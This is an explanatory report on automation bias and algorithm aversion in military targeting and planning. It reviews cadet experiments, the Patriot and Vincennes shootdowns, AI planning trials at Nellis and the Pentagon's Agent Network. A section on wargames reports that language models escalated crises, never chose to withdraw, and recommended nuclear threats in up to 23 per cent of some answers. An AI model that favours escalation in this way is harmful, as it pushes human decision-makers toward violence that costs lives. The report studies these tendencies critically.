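People tend to check a system less carefully when it is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, in a medical informatics journal, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. One likely reason is that checks rarely find an error. If 1 per cent of alerts are wrong and an officer handles 20 a shift, he will see one wrong alert every five shifts on average, and each check that finds nothing makes the next seem less worthwhile.

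The table uses invented rates to show what this does to the number of errors that get through.

| System | Wrong alerts per 1,000 | Share the officer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Very accurate | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| Very accurate, but in unfamiliar terrain | 100 | 20% | 80 |

The very accurate system is still safer in its usual conditions, even though the officer catches far fewer of its errors, so choosing a worse system just to keep people alert would make no sense. The risk rises when the system's accuracy drops and the officer's habits stay the same. Processing more alerts can also cancel the benefit. If the headquarters uses the better system to process five times as many alerts, 40 errors get through, compared with 20 before.

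### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues emailed 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who were taking a required course in international relations. 236 of them completed an online experiment for a very small course bonus. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a survey that Horowitz and Kahn ran in nine countries in 2022.

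Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by comparing the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail with a guide. They began with five untimed practice rounds that gave feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had either 10 or 7 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. The last five of these ten rounds were harder, and one of the three features could be completely hidden.

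After giving a first answer, each participant usually received a recommendation and could then keep the answer or change it. The researchers varied three things about the recommendation:

- whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether that source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through them
- whether it was right or wrong

These combinations make eight treatments. In a ninth, participants learned that their team couldn't reach them, and they had no chance to change their answer.

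The researchers limited the main comparison to the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those rounds participants could check the advice against the picture. They counted switching to a wrong answer as automation bias and failing to switch to a right one as algorithm aversion.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
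| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted share of wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages for wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The paper describes the analysed trials as those in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but judging by the totals, they appear to include every easier trial with AI advice. The 236 cadets each completed five easier trials, and four of the nine treatments involved an AI. If all nine were equally likely, about 524 trials would have included AI advice, close to the 516 in the table. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560, close to 1,592.

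About half of those trials would have contained wrong advice, so cadets followed wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time (20 trials) and members of the public about 18 per cent of the time (143 trials). A statistical model of 870 trials with wrong advice gives nearly the same rates after adjusting for differences in age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, don't overlap.

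### What the aversion figures measure

The figures of 44 and 45 per cent are much less informative. If half the cadets' trials contained correct advice, 229 is about 89 per cent of them. Cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly without help, so in many of these trials the advice probably matched a correct first answer, and keeping that answer wasn't a rejection of the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that not switching may reflect confidence in the first answer rather than distrust, but they still conclude that aversion was far more common than bias in both groups. The counts don't support that conclusion if they include trials in which the advice matched the participant's first answer.

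Switches give a better idea of whether the advice helped. If the trials were split evenly between right and wrong advice, AI advice led cadets to switch to the right answer about 29 times and to the wrong one 20 times. It led members of the public to switch to the right answer about 78 times and to the wrong one 143 times. This suggests that cadets were better at telling good advice from bad, although the figure of 29 could easily be off by ten if the split was uneven.

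### Were the cadets better calibrated?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Part of their evidence is that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when a source was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while whether the source was an AI or a human made little difference. Paying attention to test results is sensible, but the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "well-tested" source was no more accurate than the other. The experiment therefore shows that cadets responded to a claim about reliability, not that they could judge reliability themselves.

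Random assignment also meant that the advice was right only about half the time. Participants didn't know this, but anyone who could do better than chance would have scored best by ignoring the advice. Cadets scored 77 per cent in practice, so they had good reason to trust their own judgement. Members of the public scored 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, so they had little to lose by taking the advice. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect skill at recognising aircraft. A gap remains after adjusting for practice scores in the statistical model, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

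The cadets were also more cautious than the public, which clearly leaned toward agreeing that AI is more accurate than humans. More cadets disagreed than agreed. West Point's teaching on AI and combat decisions may explain this, but the experiment had no comparison group of similar young people tested in 2025 without that teaching, and the researchers say they can't prove that training made the difference.

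The three-year gap between the samples weakens the comparison. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The researchers argue that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. They also accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from tools that became available between the two tests, so the groups may differ partly because of when they were tested.

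The participants were also cadets, not commanders, with no battle to run, no superior waiting for an answer, and no lives at stake. The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no second chance to answer. The main comparison also excluded the harder rounds. This is reasonable, because someone who can't check the advice may be right to follow it. But a commander reading a list of targets often can't check it, and the results provide little evidence of how far cadets would trust a system in that situation.

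### A little knowledge

The 702 members of the public came from a sample of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each country. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used the full sample to study how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to come closest to the right level of trust. They compared this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence.

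The results followed that pattern. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little more showed automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how the adviser's competence was described also affected people's answers.

The top of this curve probably doesn't describe experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 people surveyed answered both factual questions about AI correctly, and the score for AI background also counted using translation apps, following AI news and being able to program, among other things. The West Point comparison is another reason for caution, because in its model a person's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. But that model tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve. If the curve is real, a brief introduction to AI might make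 a sceptical officer too trusting.

### What senior officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. These officers advise on strategy and have much more experience than cadets; most were between 36 and 55 years old. Each rated nine versions of an imaginary war in which the US Army used a new AI-enabled technology. The versions varied in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, precision, regulation, degree of human control and effect on casualties.

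On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. They also trusted it more when humans kept some control and when it was regulated internationally. These preferences are evidence against the idea that officers defer to machines without thinking.

But the survey measured what officers said they would trust, and an officer who says he distrusts AI for strikes may still approve its list when time is short. The scenarios also included the outcomes of using the technology, such as how many civilians had died, which a commander doesn't know when deciding whether to follow a recommendation. Lushenko notes that stated trust may amount to over-reliance if the AI then performs worse than the officers expect.

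### Israeli personnel and strike recommendations

Theories about responsibility could predict either automation bias or algorithm aversion in decisions to strike. Sharing blame with a machine may make it easier to approve a strike, an effect that ethicists call moral buffering. But people tend to blame harmful actions more than harmful failures to act, which may make an officer reluctant to kill on a machine's advice.

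For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in July in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close copy of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if the strike was likely to harm many civilians. More detailed information removed the difference, Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). He reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

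This is valuable evidence because the participants were military personnel and the decisions resembled real ones. But a preference for human advice doesn't show that people check AI advice well enough. Suppose 60 per cent of participants approve a bad strike when a human recommends it and 50 per cent do so when the system recommends it. They trust the system less than the human, but half of them still approve a bad strike on its advice. Preferring the human is also not necessarily a mistake, and it counts as aversion only if the system is at least as reliable.

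If extra detail makes people more willing to approve the system's recommendations, that could be an improvement or a danger, depending on whether the recommendations are sound. Participants who knew that researchers were studying their decisions may also have taken more care than a tired officer with a long list to review. Israeli officers described short reviews of Lavender's recommendations, but their accounts don't necessarily contradict the experiment, because they worked under wartime pressure and rules that allowed them to skip checks.

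### Labels that made no difference

In 2024, 81 Australian officer cadets watched video clips in which an unknown person approached or walked past friendly troops. They played the gunner of a remote weapon and could fire by clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed them to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels, like those from object-recognition software, and others had none. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to how often cadets made the right decision (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*).

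The cadets made many mistakes that correct labels might have prevented. In one series of clips, the person carried either a rifle or a camera. The paper's estimates imply that, with the clearer footage, cadets decided correctly about 90% of the time when the person carried a rifle but only about 30% of the time when it was a camera. They apparently shot many people who posed no threat, and accurate labels had no detectable effect on how often this happened.

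The researchers had told the cadets beforehand that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer what they see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar tool. The study had only 81 participants and could have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't establish that labels have no influence. It is still evidence against the assumption that soldiers will automatically believe whatever appears on the screen.

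The gunners in this experiment could see the person they had to judge. An officer who receives only coordinates and a score can't check them against what he sees, so he may rely on the software much more than they did.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The standard practice of favouring the automatic settings made matters worse.

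On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning to base. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery. The crew queried the aircraft's identification equipment and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men on board.

A British Ministry of Defence inquiry (2004) found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, because they covered weapons from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. It also found that Patriot training taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and gave too little attention to false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

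On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers brought to readiness while the battery was in automatic mode, and the system then fired by itself. If that is right, nobody weighed and accepted a recommendation to fire, and the error was partly a failure to understand what the order would do.

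The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic. This makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when people can't react fast enough. But it put too much trust in the system for a campaign in which the panel counted only nine engagements with enemy missiles and allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on just one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and about 30 per cent of its missile warnings would have been wrong.

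### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of harm from algorithm aversion. They say that Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), supports only part of this account.

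Aegis recorded an aircraft that was climbing steadily and sending a type of transponder code that airliners use, though military aircraft can send it too. The system didn't combine these clues to identify the aircraft as an airliner. It labeled the aircraft as unknown and assumed to be an enemy because it had taken off from Iran.

Crew members also reported things that the recorded data don't support. One operator reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. Investigators thought he had probably left his equipment set to the area around Bandar Abbas airport, which military aircraft also used, so that it picked up a signal from an aircraft on the ground. Another operator reported that the approaching aircraft was descending. The ship's large screens didn't show altitude, so operators had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.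 The change of track number may have added to the confusion, since later analysts noted that the airliner's old number had been reassigned to another aircraft, which was descending.

The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes to decide. One officer warned that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged him. But the aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings, and Rogers heard reports of a fighter diving towards his ship.

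The investigation concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on data from the Aegis combat system. To that extent, Kahn and colleagues are right that people can do terrible harm by disregarding sound automated data. But algorithm aversion means rejecting an output, and the crew seem to have misread or missed much of the data, which left Rogers relying on what they told him. Telling him to trust Aegis more would have helped only if someone had read the altitude and the code correctly, and the label "assumed enemy" would have misled him.

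The Patriot software misidentified the Tornado, and the crew acted on the error. The Vincennes crew drew the wrong conclusion themselves, from measurements that were mostly right. A general instruction to trust automation less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the airliner.

### When the rules require reliance

Sometimes people rely on a system because they have orders to. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from an aircraft carrier. During the catapult launch, a computer sets the angle the aircraft needs to clear the deck. Pilots must keep their hands off the control stick, because correcting the angle by hand makes a crash more likely. The flight manual tells them to try to stay "out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely.

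A pilot who obeys this rule isn't showing automation bias, because the computer handles the launch better than even an excellent pilot and catapult launches vary little. The Patriot crews also broadly followed their training, but their system was less reliable in the conditions they faced. Kahn and colleagues draw the same distinction. If standing procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and its senior officers rather than with the operator's judgement.

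It is often hard to tell whether misplaced trust comes from individuals or from their organization. The Israeli army's rules let officers adopt Lavender's lists, but an officer could still have looked further in a doubtful case. RUSI suggests that hurried reviews in Gaza probably had several causes, including automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and analysts' fatigue. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old records before the Minab strike may have made that assumption individually or picked it up from the way their headquarters worked.

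An experiment could separate these causes by giving similar officers the same recommendations under different orders. Suppose 100 of the recommendations are wrong. Officers with 20 seconds for each catch 10 of them, while officers with ten minutes and access to the original intelligence catch 70. The difference of 60 would be due to the orders. The 30 errors the second group misses could come from automation bias or from evidence too poor to reveal the mistake. To tell which, researchers could give a third group the same time and evidence but no recommendations. If those officers judge the 30 targets correctly, the recommendations probably misled the second group.

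Kahn and colleagues recommend laboratory experiments with whole teams. Such experiments could also test what happens when a superior expects quick approval. In the West Point and Australian experiments, cadets decided alone, so neither experiment shows how often an officer who doubts the system would speak up.

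## How automated planning changes a commander's options

Planning software generates courses of action, the candidate plans a commander chooses from, for dealing with the forces on the map. A staff working by hand may have time to prepare three, while software can produce hundreds, score them and list the top few first. The people who design the score therefore influence the decision before the commander sees any plans.

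### From an objective to a ranked list

Staff enter an objective into the planning software, such as stopping three enemy battalions east of a river, along with the units they have and limits on fuel, time and where artillery may fire. The software then combines units, tasks, routes and times into candidate plans. If eight companies can each take one of four tasks, there are $4^8$, or 65,536, ways to assign the tasks, before considering routes or timing.

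Programs often search large numbers of possible plans by starting with a few, changing them piece by piece and keeping the changes that raise the score. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind from the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The method generates thousands of alternative plans for one battalion, using those it has already scored to guide the next ones.

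Planning software removes plans that break a constraint. If the database shows that a company has enough fuel for 40 km, the software removes any plan that requires the company to travel 60 km, even if a fuel truck reached it this morning and the database has not been updated.

The remaining plans get a score. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026), which sets out a benchmark for planning software, uses the formula

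$$q = 0.5e - 0.3c - 0.2r$$

where $e$ is effectiveness, $c$ is cost and $r$ is risk. The table applies it to three invented plans for the bridge, then halves the weight on risk from 0.2 to 0.1.

| Plan | Effectiveness | Cost | Risk | Score, risk weight 0.2 | Score, risk weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the bridge | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | **0.19** | 0.20 |
| Defend the west bank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
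| Attack across the bridge | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.14 | **0.23** |

Changing one weight reverses the ranking, although nothing has changed on the ground. The weight expresses how much danger the commander will accept, but a developer may have chosen it months earlier. Errors in the estimates also affect the scores. If the software underestimates the attack's effectiveness by 0.1, the attack's score is 0.05 too low, which equals the gap between the top and bottom plans in the first ranking.

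Now suppose that 4,000 civilians in a town east of the river need the bridge to escape. The formula has no term for them, so a plan loses no points for trapping them. A better plan might be to hold off the tanks for six hours while the civilians cross, then destroy the bridge. But the delay uses more resources and adds risk, and the plan earns no points for the people it saves. Software that searches for higher scores will discard this plan, and the commander will never see it.

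Staff could add 0.1 to the score of any plan that keeps the bridge open. At the original weights, defending the west bank would then rank first with 0.27 and destroying the bridge would rank last with 0.19. But the software can account for civilians only if someone first thinks to include them.

*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* describes software that generates several enemy responses to a friendly plan and selects the one that is best for the enemy. This can expose a plan that works only if the enemy does not react. But the plan may look safer than it is if the software does not generate the response the enemy chooses.

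### The trials at Nellis

The US Air Force has tested such tools in a series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. A squadron from Nellis Air Force Base runs them at an unclassified office in Las Vegas. The third trial, in autumn 2025, involved tools from six companies and one Air Force team, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain.

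According to the Air Force's own account in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the software produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent of those from the best tool were "viable and tactically valid". People working without the tools typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the standard. The speeds are approximate, because Henley also quotes a claim that the tools were up to 90 per cent faster, which would mean about two minutes instead of one.

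"Viable" has a narrow meaning here. According to an article in War on the Rocks, it means that a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. A viable plan can still be a bad idea. Destroying the bridge would be viable even with 4,000 civilians on the wrong side. The Air Force's account doesn't give the number of plans it rated or the detailed criteria, so outsiders can't check how demanding the test was.

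The 97 per cent figure also comes from the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent describes people in general. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the company behind the best tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The planning time of under a minute evidently leaves out this preparation, which a headquarters would have to repeat whenever reports arrived in a new format.

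The human planners had about 20 pages to read beforehand, then spent an hour on unfamiliar problems under deliberate pressure. They had to protect a drifting Navy ship and investigate a strange electromagnetic signal, although most had trained for air operations. One had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People often forgot or misremembered the new information, while the best software retained all of it. This is an advantage in war, where planners also face unfamiliar problems. But the trial did not compare the tools with experienced planners doing work they know.

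Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. If software got each step right 97 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, it would get all 13 right about 67 per cent of the time.

In an earlier trial, in July 2025, planning software had to match weapons and aircraft to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), it generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to generate three. Not all of the software's plans were usable. Major General Robert Claude said its errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. An officer could easily miss a mistake like that.

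The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software's accuracy in the July trial was on par with that of humans. That doesn't contradict Claude, because people make mistakes too. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that one company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and that a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. The developers had only two weeks to write the software, so the trial doesn't show what a longer programme could achieve or whether the tools would remain reliable over months of use.

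The autumn trial may have been poorly suited to catching the weather mistakes that Claude described. Henley reports that the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff manually added effects such as closed airfields.

In May 2026 the Air Force connected three tools in a single workflow. One identified possible threats, another matched forces to them and a third generated courses of action. Ohlund said that early trends again showed much faster decisions but that analysis was continuing (DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a further trial but gives no viability figures. In it, Ohlund says the series is moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. A viability rate will be even less informative for such problems, because several plans may be workable and the difficulty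 is choosing which losses to accept.

Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promises to cut planning time by 36 per cent but doesn't explain how the company measured this or whether the plans were as good.

### More plans and fewer ideas

Supporters argue that these tools give commanders more options. In the July trial, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Some operators found unfamiliar options among them. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needs to investigate something, though a satellite might do the job without endangering the aircraft. Software could also weaken groupthink by listing an option that nobody in the room wants to raise.

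Three hundred plans may contain very few distinct ideas, because a program that keeps adjusting its best plans tends to finish with slight variations of them. If the top ten all involve an attack across the same bridge and differ only in their starting times, the commander is choosing among versions of one plan. Nobody is likely to look further down the list, because reading all 300 plans at a minute each would take five hours. The Air Force has published the number of options, but not how different they were or whether people made better choices with them.

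Critics also worry about anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a given starting point. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel in front of participants that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65.

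A plausible draft plan is likely to influence planners at least as much as a random number from a wheel influences people's estimates in anchoring experiments. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant in the autumn trial, told Henley that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Improving a draft saves time, but a planner whose draft calls for an attack across the bridge may spend the hour perfecting the attack and never consider waiting. Researchers could test this by having half the planners write their own plan before they see the software's and half afterwards, then comparing how much the final plans differ. The published accounts of the Nellis trials report no such test.

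Planning doctrine can narrow the list as well. Schubert and colleagues use field manuals to estimate how battles will end and how fast units will advance. Suppose a manual assumes that tanks move through forest at 1 km an hour. A quick advance along a forest track will then score badly, even if surprise is a good reason to try it. An enemy who has the manual can also guess which plan will score well. Officers learn from the same manuals, so the software doesn't introduce this bias, but a program with a fixed table can't ignore the manual the way an officer who has walked the track can.

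The effects of lost practice would take longer to appear. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's staff college, draw on Aristotle to argue that people acquire judgement by exercising it. Officers who repeatedly defer to software may therefore lose judgement even if its recommendations are good. War on the Rocks argues that a staff without the habit of planning by hand may be helpless when the network fails. Both arguments are plausible, but neither source measures the loss.

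In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28 per cent of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22 per cent of those they later did without it. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have contributed to the decline. An army could find a similar decline among its staff officers harder to notice, because they plan real battles far more rarely than these doctors examine patients.

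### Language models in wargames

Planning tools may also use language models to suggest courses of action, and *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) notes that these models could do so quickly. Wargames can show which actions the models tend to select.

The early results came from models that developers have long since replaced. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with human experts in a game about a conflict between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether researchers had them act out a discussion between players or asked directly for the team's decision. In another 2024 experiment, which *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises, models played eight countries in a 14-day crisis. All the models escalated,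 at unpredictable times.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on four crisis simulations that American universities had run with student teams. The models received the same briefings and menus of actions as the students. The table shows how often each model picked the same action as the students.

| Model | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
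| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each menu had three to six actions, so picking at random would match the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models agreed with the students about as often as random picks would have. This doesn't mean that the models chose badly, because the students weren't experts and two student teams in the same role might also have disagreed.

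The models agreed with one another slightly more than they did with the students. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models alone scored 0.41, and adding the students lowered the score to 0.39. This weakly supports the idea that different models will offer a commander much the same options.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. None ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. A planning tool with the same tendency could give a commander many options for continuing to fight and none for making concessions or withdrawing, and the commander might not notice the omission.

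The largest recent test comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which sells planning software and so has an interest in the results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They varied the wording and the country the model advised, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

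In scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 27 showed a statistically significant difference on escalation, but none did on whether a country should build nuclear weapons. Replacing one model with another could therefore change the advice on escalation but leave the advice on building nuclear weapons much the same. For seven of the eight models, nuclear choices were most common when the model advised North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

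When researchers put the same escalation question to a model five times, all five answers matched only 43 per cent of the time. A model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would repeat it five times in a row only about 44 per cent of the time, so the answers need not have been close to random. The researchers also shuffled the order of the options between runs, which may account for some of the changes. Still, an officer who asked only once could not tell whether the answer was the model's usual one.

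Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers or human answers to compare the models' answers with, and they warn that a fixed menu can leave out what a model would otherwise propose. None of the 2026 tests compares the models with experienced officers. The 2024 game is still the closest comparison with experts, but its models are out of date.

### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to give commanders options during operations. It uses AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the agents will analyse operational data and recommend courses of action, starting with military decision-making and "predictive targeting". The Pentagon's chief AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America.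 In November the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office but said existing programmes would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

Edwards (2026) writes in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that the network's AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into structured options within seconds. At Nellis, people set the problems for the software to solve, but software that scans continuously can also influence which problems a commander hears about. An officer may receive three options for striking a convoy before anyone has asked whether the convoy matters, which leaves the officer little chance to form an independent view.

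The Pentagon says people will keep authority over targeting decisions and that the system will undergo rigorous testing. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports continuing concerns about how much power such agents will have and who will govern them. No public results yet show how many of the system's target options are sound.

### Twenty people and 2,000

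Faster planning also changes how many people a headquarters needs. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare 20 Maven users with the 2,000 people who did such targeting work in 2003. The comparison measures labour and doesn't establish that the smaller group made as few mistakes. The two groups also worked 19 years apart, so better communications and other equipment may account for part of the reduction in staff.

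Suppose a group of 20 people and a group of 2,000 each receive 1,000 target nominations in a 12-hour shift. The smaller group has 14.4 person-minutes for each nomination, and the larger has 24 person-hours. The larger group would spend much of that time telephoning, copying coordinates and preparing slides, which leaves less for checking the nominations. If software takes over only those tasks, the checking need not become less thorough.

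The effect of automated planning depends on how the headquarters uses the time saved. Suppose 20 people spend 60 minutes preparing each target and 30 minutes checking it, and software cuts the preparation to six minutes.

| What the headquarters does | Targets per shift | Checking time per target |
|---|---|---|
| Works without the software | 160 | 30 minutes |
| Keeps the number of targets the same | 160 | 84 minutes |
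| Keeps the checking time the same | 400 | 30 minutes |
| Processes 1,000 targets | 1,000 | 8.4 minutes |

Staffs are more likely to use saved time for checking when something else limits the number of strikes, such as a shortage of missiles or a short list of targets, because extra nominations then achieve little. They are more likely to use it for extra targets when the enemy can move before a strike or when superiors judge them by their output. In the May 2026 trial, an Air Force captain said that his team had needed up to an hour for one task and could now complete five or six in that time (DefenseScoop). The pace of US strikes on the day of the Minab attack suggests that staffs there also used at least some of the time Maven saved to process more targets.

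Automated planning can also remove limits on the number of strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that faster targeting will soon leave artillery without ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. They propose using software to speed up resupply and to shorten the 72 hours that the US military takes to plan a day's air sorties. Both changes could help a force win, but they would also remove delays that give staff time to find mistakes.

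A headquarters can instead use the saving to employ fewer people. War on the Rocks argues that a smaller staff would be easier to move and harder for an enemy to detect. It recommends cutting people who compile information and keeping the experienced officers who can challenge a plan. But each casualty matters more in a small staff. An attack that kills two people in a headquarters of 20 removes a tenth of its staff and perhaps the only person who understands the fuel plan.

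Preparing the data may also take more people than the headline figure suggests. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the main obstacle to wider use was access to data, much of which individual units keep in slides and their own spreadsheets. Someone has to organize it, as the company with the best tool did at Nellis. Many junior officers also learn what a plan needs by compiling such information, so an army that cuts those jobs may later have fewer experienced planners to check the software's work.

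## Safeguards, training and rules

Armed forces often answer worries about targeting software by promising that a person will approve every strike. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September this may not be enough. Whether it is enough depends on what that person can do in the time between receiving a recommendation and approving it.

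### What an approval step needs

To review a proposed target usefully, an officer needs time, independent information, competence and the authority to refuse. Suppose a detector labels a crane near a bridge "launcher, 0.90". An officer with 20 seconds can only read the label. An officer with ten minutes but only the photograph the detector misclassified may well make the same mistake. Drone video would help only an officer who knows what a launcher looks like. Even an officer who recognises the crane may approve the strike if a general has demanded 1,000 targets by morning.

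Expertise only partly protects people against wrong advice from an algorithm. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists could see the scans and were under no pressure to agree. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

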